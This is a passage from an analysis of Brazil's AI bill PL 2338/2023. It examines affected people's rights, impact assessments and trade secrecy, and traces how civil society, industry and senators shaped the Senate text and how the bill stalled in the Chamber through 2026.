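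Individual rights do little about this kind of bias. A mother could ask why her son has a high score and correct a mistake in his file, but every entry in the file might be accurate. The bias comes from the families missing from the data, and she can't correct their records. An assessment before launch or a collective lawsuit would be more likely to expose it. The original bill also requires public bodies to use up-to-date data that represents the affected population in high-risk systems. That rule could have helped in both cases, but the November draft leaves it out.

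It is also unclear whether a Brazilian version of Alerta Niñez would count as high-risk. The system doesn't decide who gets a benefit, but it might help set priorities for an essential public service. Under the draft, a family's right to an explanation would depend on how a regulator or court read the high-risk list's entry on essential public services.

### A refused applicant

Suppose Brazil runs a similar aid programme again, and the system refuses a street vendor because an old record still shows her in a formal job. The original bill could prevent this mistake before she applies. The ministry would have to hold hearings and present information there on the data and the test results, and the impact assessment might reveal that the employment records were out of date. The November draft drops the hearings but keeps the assessment.

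After the refusal, she asks for an explanation. Under the original, the ministry could take thirty days to answer if it uses its extension, which is a long time for someone who needs the money for food. The draft sets no fixed limit. Once she finds out about the old record, she can ask for it to be corrected, under the original or under the data protection law that the draft preserves. She can also contest the refusal and request a human review.

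Neither version sets a deadline for that review, so if hundreds of thousands of people ask at once, the queue may move from the courts to the ministry. The reviewer may also look at the same faulty record and confirm the refusal. The original version lets the ministry replace human review with another effective procedure if it proves that human review is impossible. It must still reconsider the case in light of her arguments, so it could not just run the same check again.

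Under the draft, she could lose the right to a review. The draft lists systems that decide eligibility for aid as high-risk, but it exempts narrow procedural tasks, and the ministry might argue that this system only compares two databases. Although that argument looks weak when a mismatch leads directly to a refusal, the ministry could rely on it until a regulator or a judge disagreed. She might not know that she was denied a review because of how the system was classified.

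If the ministry still refuses, she can complain to the authorities or go to court. A collective case could help everyone with the same outdated record, including people who could not afford a lawsuit. The original would make the ministry liable for any damage without proof of fault, because the system is high-risk. The draft leaves liability to existing law, but requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage or the system makes the facts too hard to prove.

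The bill's individual rights don't help someone who never managed to apply, since a person without documents or a phone may have no automated decision to contest. Of the four forms of exclusion, these rights deal best with database errors. The other three require a study to find out who is missing, which was the purpose of the 2022 demand for in-person participation.

### Cost and confidentiality

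The objections that matter most to industry appear in amendments by several senators, who wanted a lighter assessment. Gomes partly accepted ten of these amendments to remove what he called excessive requirements. The case for a lighter assessment is that a company must pay specialists for the first study and each update, and a small company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's final session, Gomes thanks the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the National Confederation of Industry, among others, for their support.

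Both versions already limit the burden by requiring an impact assessment only for high-risk systems. The original lets the regulator set different conditions for small companies and start-ups. The draft allows simplified assessments and lets a company combine the assessment with the impact report that data protection law may require. A proposal recorded by the Câmara dos Deputados would extend flexibility to smaller municipalities, while making a simple preliminary assessment compulsory for everyone. Easing the requirements for poor municipalities makes sense, but their residents may depend on public benefits more than most people do, so a simplified assessment would still have to check for wrongful refusals.

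Senator Amin objected to the number of people who could claim rights. He argued that the definition of an affected person creates great legal uncertainty because it includes people whom a system helps, leaves no worse off, or affects only indirectly. There is little reason to make a company explain itself to people who have lost nothing, but indirect effects can be harmful. The children of a refused aid applicant, for example, may go hungry. The Senado Federal's official record of the floor debate shows that Amin withdrew his amendment.

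Another senator, Mecias de Jesus, wanted to make the rights of people affected by high-risk systems subject to trade secrecy, technical feasibility and usefulness, among other conditions. Gomes rejected the change, saying that the text was already balanced. The text does protect secrets in several places. A company may reasonably worry that a full account of its model would help competitors, and a ministry may worry that such an account would help fraudsters pass its checks.

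Derechos Digitales held that business secrecy should not stop anyone from auditing a system or keep individuals and society from understanding how it works. An auditor can examine a system under a duty of confidentiality, and the street vendor needs to know only which record led to her refusal, so the source code need not be published. The organisation's case is even stronger for government systems, because the Constitution and Brazil's access to information law already oblige the state to be transparent.

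The draft does not clearly provide for even a confidential inspection. It lets regulators demand a company's preliminary assessment "respecting" commercial and industrial secrets, which could mean either that the regulator must keep those secrets confidential or that the company may withhold them. Under the second reading, a company could hide the information a regulator needs to check whether the company classified its system correctly.

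## The campaign over the bill's text

Civil society groups campaigned to keep PL 2338/2023 strict, while industry groups and several senators worked to loosen it. The Senate weakened the chapters on rights and impact assessments but kept them. The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025 and does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026.

### The Rights on the Net Coalition

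The Rights on the Net Coalition had 51 member organisations in 2022. They had already helped shape Brazil's internet rights law, the Marco Civil, and its data protection law. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes how the coalition published a petition in April 2023 and a letter supporting the bill that June. The coalition also produced legal analyses, wrote to legislators, met them in person and campaigned against facial recognition in public spaces.

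It is unclear whether Derechos Digitales has ever belonged to the coalition. The coalition sent its own submission to the commission of jurists on 30 June 2022, almost three weeks after Derechos Digitales did. Both wanted enforceable duties and a human rights impact assessment. But the coalition demanded a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, while Derechos Digitales would have accepted either specific limits or a law that did not address the subject. The coalition's later statements therefore cannot be treated as the views of Derechos Digitales, let alone Souza's.

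In its submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) also asked for bans on predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring, and wanted the regulator to be able to add to the list. It asked for a right to human review and for liability that did not depend on proving fault. It also wanted AI systems to be lawful only if they were actively anti-racist. The coalition questioned whether Brazil should create a new authority for each new technology, but warned that without an independent body the law might not be enforced.

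The coalition also made a demand that suited AI developers. It wanted copyright law to allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, at least for research, development and innovation. It cited a Brazilian immunologist who had used photographs to train a program that uses an ordinary microscope to detect the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The project might have been impossible if he had needed to find and pay the owner of every photograph.

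Derechos Digitales had also asked for a larger commission and for public consultation on the wording of any public security rules. The coalition wanted an open debate with people from every region and sector. The Senate partly met these requests, with twelve hearings by July 2024 according to Gomes. But the committee held none on the draft of 28 November or on the changes Gomes made the following week.

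### Pontes's text and the stalled votes

In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, proposed a text that dropped the chapters on rights, governance and impact assessments, which contained most of what the coalition wanted. The committee did not adopt his text, and Gomes kept all three subjects in his drafts.

Pontes got some of what he wanted through smaller amendments. Gomes partly accepted two of his amendments on the law's scope and the rights of people affected by high-risk systems, according to the minutes of the committee's last session (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). Pontes had also written five of the ten amendments that Gomes used to lighten the impact assessment.

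The committee first tried to vote on the bill in mid-2024. Gomes presented reports on 7 and 18 June and a revised text on 4 July, and the committee put the bill on its agenda for 9 July. The official record of Pacheco's bill shows at least 28 new amendments between 3 and 11 July. Senator Marcos Rogério, of the right-wing Liberal Party (PL), asked the committee to postpone the discussion and the vote. The committee postponed the bill on 9 July and did not take up a new version until 28 November.

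Brasil de Fato blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. Marcos Rogério's requests confirm the resistance, but the official record does not explain why the committee agreed to wait.

Industry got a formal hearing during the delay. On 4 September the committee discussed self-regulation and good practice with five speakers. They were a lawyer from CNI; a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association based in Washington; a Brazilian lawyer; the director of a Rio de Janeiro research institute; and a representative of a Washington policy centre.

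### Industry's case and the coalition's reply

Brazilian industry also saw reasons to have an AI law. In its study of the bill, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, argued that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty and makes it harder for companies to use AI safely. It wanted clear regulation that would encourage innovation without giving up safety or fundamental rights. The dispute was therefore mostly about how much the law should require and who should decide the details.

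The case for self-regulation is that companies know their own systems and can change internal rules faster than Congress can change a law. Gomes accepted part of this reasoning. He removed a provision on a designated person in charge of AI governance so that companies could decide how to organise themselves. He also described the November draft as a move away from Europe's "precautionary" approach, and cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy as evidence that the approach had been too burdensome.

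Concern about cost also motivated a change that Senator Izalci Lucas proposed. Earlier drafts let regulators consider large-scale use when deciding whether a system was high-risk. Gomes deleted this criterion on the grounds that most AI systems use large amounts of data, so it could have imposed a heavy burden on nearly all of them. But he confused the amount of data a system uses with the number of people it affects. A hospital might train a program on millions of scans and use it on a few patients a week, while a simple rule in a benefits system could affect millions of people.

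The coalition had answered the argument for self-regulation in 2022, saying that the country should replace voluntary transparency with binding duties. It compared AI regulation with consumer protection. Businesses, especially advertisers and large conglomerates, resisted Brazil's consumer code when it came into force in the early 1990s. Yet the code led companies to set up customer service departments and put expiry dates on products, and the coalition said that nobody now disputed its value.

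The comparison shows that early opposition from business does not reliably predict how a law will turn out. It does not show that every duty in the AI bill is worth its cost, which the coalition did not estimate. The coalition made a more specific argument about competition, saying that AI can help dominant companies fix prices or drive out smaller rivals, so a lightly regulated market might not favour the small firms that lawmakers hoped to protect.

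### The concessions before the Senate vote

The draft of 28 November listed seventeen main changes, and Gomes called it "even more pro-innovation" than the previous one. At least one change went further than the amendment that prompted it. According to Gomes's summary, Senator Mara Gabrilli had asked only for a quicker way to accept foreign authorities' analyses in the preliminary assessment, but he responded by making the assessment voluntary.

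The committee planned to vote on 3 December but postponed again. According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*, senators from the government and the opposition objected to two points in the report, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond. The two sides then made a deal. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed some passages so the committee could approve the bill on 5 December by a symbolic vote, in which senators do not record their positions.

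The main disagreement was over "information integrity", the idea that AI systems should support reliable and accurate information. Humberto Costa of the governing Workers' Party (PT) defended it in the committee on 5 December. He said the bill dealt with the companies that produce AI, not with people who spread false news, and that someone who asks an AI system for an article should be able to trust the information in it. Later in the session, Marcos Rogério asked who would decide what was reliable and warned that the wording could help create a "ministry of truth".

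Marcos Rogério got most of what he wanted. Gomes took social media algorithms off the high-risk list and deleted an article that linked generative AI to information integrity and free expression. The table shows who proposed the main changes and what happened to them.

| Change sought | Sponsor | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the chapters on rights, governance and impact assessments | Marcos Pontes | Failed, but later amendments weakened them |
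| Lighten the impact assessment | Pontes and five other senators | Partly accepted |
| Remove large-scale use as a sign of high risk | Izalci Lucas | Accepted |
| Take social media algorithms off the high-risk list | Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas | Accepted |
| Remove the ban on live biometric identification | Mecias de Jesus | Rejected |
| Guarantee human review for workers | Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho | Rejected |
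| Give employers' confederations seats in the regulatory system | Laércio Oliveira | Rejected |
| Create free-trade zones for AI data centres | Carlos Viana | Rejected |

Industry did not get everything it might have wanted. Gomes refused the seats for employers because the regulatory system was meant to coordinate public bodies, not represent economic sectors. He rejected the free-trade zones because tax-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment manufacturers.

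The bill also gained support from artists. At the committee's last session, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues presented a letter backing the report's copyright protections. Its signatories included the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but wanted it in the copyright law instead. The artists' campaign was at odds with the coalition's 2022 request for easier data mining, but Gomes thanked both groups for their support.

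That list also included CNI, which he said had "indicated convergence" with the text and with some recommendations. His thanks are evidence that both sides could accept the compromise, but not that either agreed with every part of it.

Reports of how many amendments Gomes accepted vary between 49 and 85 because they refer to different versions:

- **49** comes from the first version of his report of 28 November, with 26 amendments accepted in full and 23 in part. The version he read to the committee that day raised the total to 55.
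- **85** comes from the report that the committee approved on 5 December, with 27 accepted in full and 58 in part. Amendment 183 appears on both lists, so the actual number is 84.

Senators had submitted 198 amendments by then and withdrawn four. The total is a poor measure of how much the bill changed, because an amendment could do anything from clarifying an abbreviation to removing an entire category of high-risk systems.

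The deal held on the Senate floor. Senators filed another 45 amendments but withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. PT, PL and the Progressistas party had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment but dropped their requests. The Senate adopted the committee's text on 10 December, with four senators opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

### Evidence of lobbying

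The official documents show which senators proposed each change, which ones Gomes accepted and the reasons he gave. They also show that CNI took part in the September hearing and made its views known to him. They do not show who asked the senators to propose their amendments, or what anyone said in private meetings.

Claims about technology companies come mostly from journalists and campaigners. Shortly before the planned vote of 3 December, Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and CNI as opponents of the bill. CIVICUS says content recommendation was removed from the high-risk list because of pressure from technology companies. It also quotes the investigative journalist Laís Martins, who wrote that Brazilian industry groups and data centre executives had joined the push for weaker rules.

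The claim is plausible because Google and Meta had an interest in keeping recommendation algorithms off the list. But the senators who wanted the change had their own political reasons. Marcos Rogério linked it to a case about the Marco Civil that was then before the Supreme Court, and argued that only elected representatives should regulate online speech. He might have proposed the same amendment without any company asking him to.

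In the CIVICUS study, Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, alleges more broadly that Microsoft, AI companies and business associations, particularly those tied to agribusiness, have lobbied against the bill's due process rules. The study provides no documents to support this. Curzi also says that PL 21/2020 is "still alive", but the Senate archived that bill when it passed PL 2338/2023. She may mean that its approach still has supporters, which is true.

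Her point about unequal access is easier to accept. Most of the agencies campaigners need to persuade are in Brasília, while many civil society groups are based in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo or the north-east. A large company can pay for lawyers and regular trips to the capital more easily than a small organisation can. This gives companies more chances to persuade legislators, but it doesn't prove they caused any particular amendment.

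CIVICUS credits pressure from civil society for the Senate's decision to hold hearings and write a new bill. The coalition pressed for stronger rules, but the commission's chair had his own legal objections to PL 21/2020, so that pressure may not fully explain the decision.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In May the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for it, as Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* reported. He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had steered Brazil's tax reform through the Chamber, as rapporteur. Luísa Canziani, who had written the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020, became the committee chair.

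The committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The coalition began meeting more often with members of Congress that autumn.

On 8 December 2025, the government sent Congress a separate bill to establish the national system that would regulate AI. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a paper from an association of Brazilian lawyers, explains that the system would be led by the data protection authority, which had by then become a full regulatory agency. PL 2338/2023 already provided for such a system, but the government may have wanted to avoid a constitutional challenge, since only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies.

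In a letter published two days later, the coalition called for more transparency and a larger role for civil society, and asked to see Ribeiro's report, which he had not made public. Derechos Digitales had made a similar request in 2022. Without the wording, people at a hearing can comment on general themes but cannot tell whether a right has gained a new exception.

The committee finished the year without voting on the bill, although Ribeiro had said it would. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) warned that the lack of rules for AI in the 2026 elections could cause conflict between Congress and the courts. Senator Rodrigo Cunha had made a similar point in December 2024, when he told the Senate committee that judges would fill any gaps legislators left.

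On 9 June 2026, Motta again ruled out a vote. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Without one, the Senate could reject the Chamber's changes and restore its own text. But negotiations between the leaders of the two houses are harder for outside groups to follow than a committee debate.

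A week later, Ribeiro asked Congress to give priority to a bill with incentives for data centres. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that Ribeiro did not want to add the incentives to the AI bill. If they are kept separate, deputies who want the investment at least do not have to accept weaker safeguards to get it.

By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies meanwhile had no general AI law but had to follow strict new rules from the electoral court. Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as continuing to work on digital policy during the election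 campaign.

After the elections, the Chamber turned to another technology bill, which would give Brazil's competition authority more power over large digital platforms. On 17 November, Motta expected a vote the following week (Vilanova 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). The Chamber has since passed it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The bill addresses some of the coalition's concerns about competition but does not replace PL 2338/2023.

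If the deputies do not vote before the new legislature begins in February 2027, the bill will remain pending because it came from the Senate, but the special committee will end with the current legislature. The new Chamber would then have to create another committee or bring the bill to a vote another way, and might appoint a new rapporteur.
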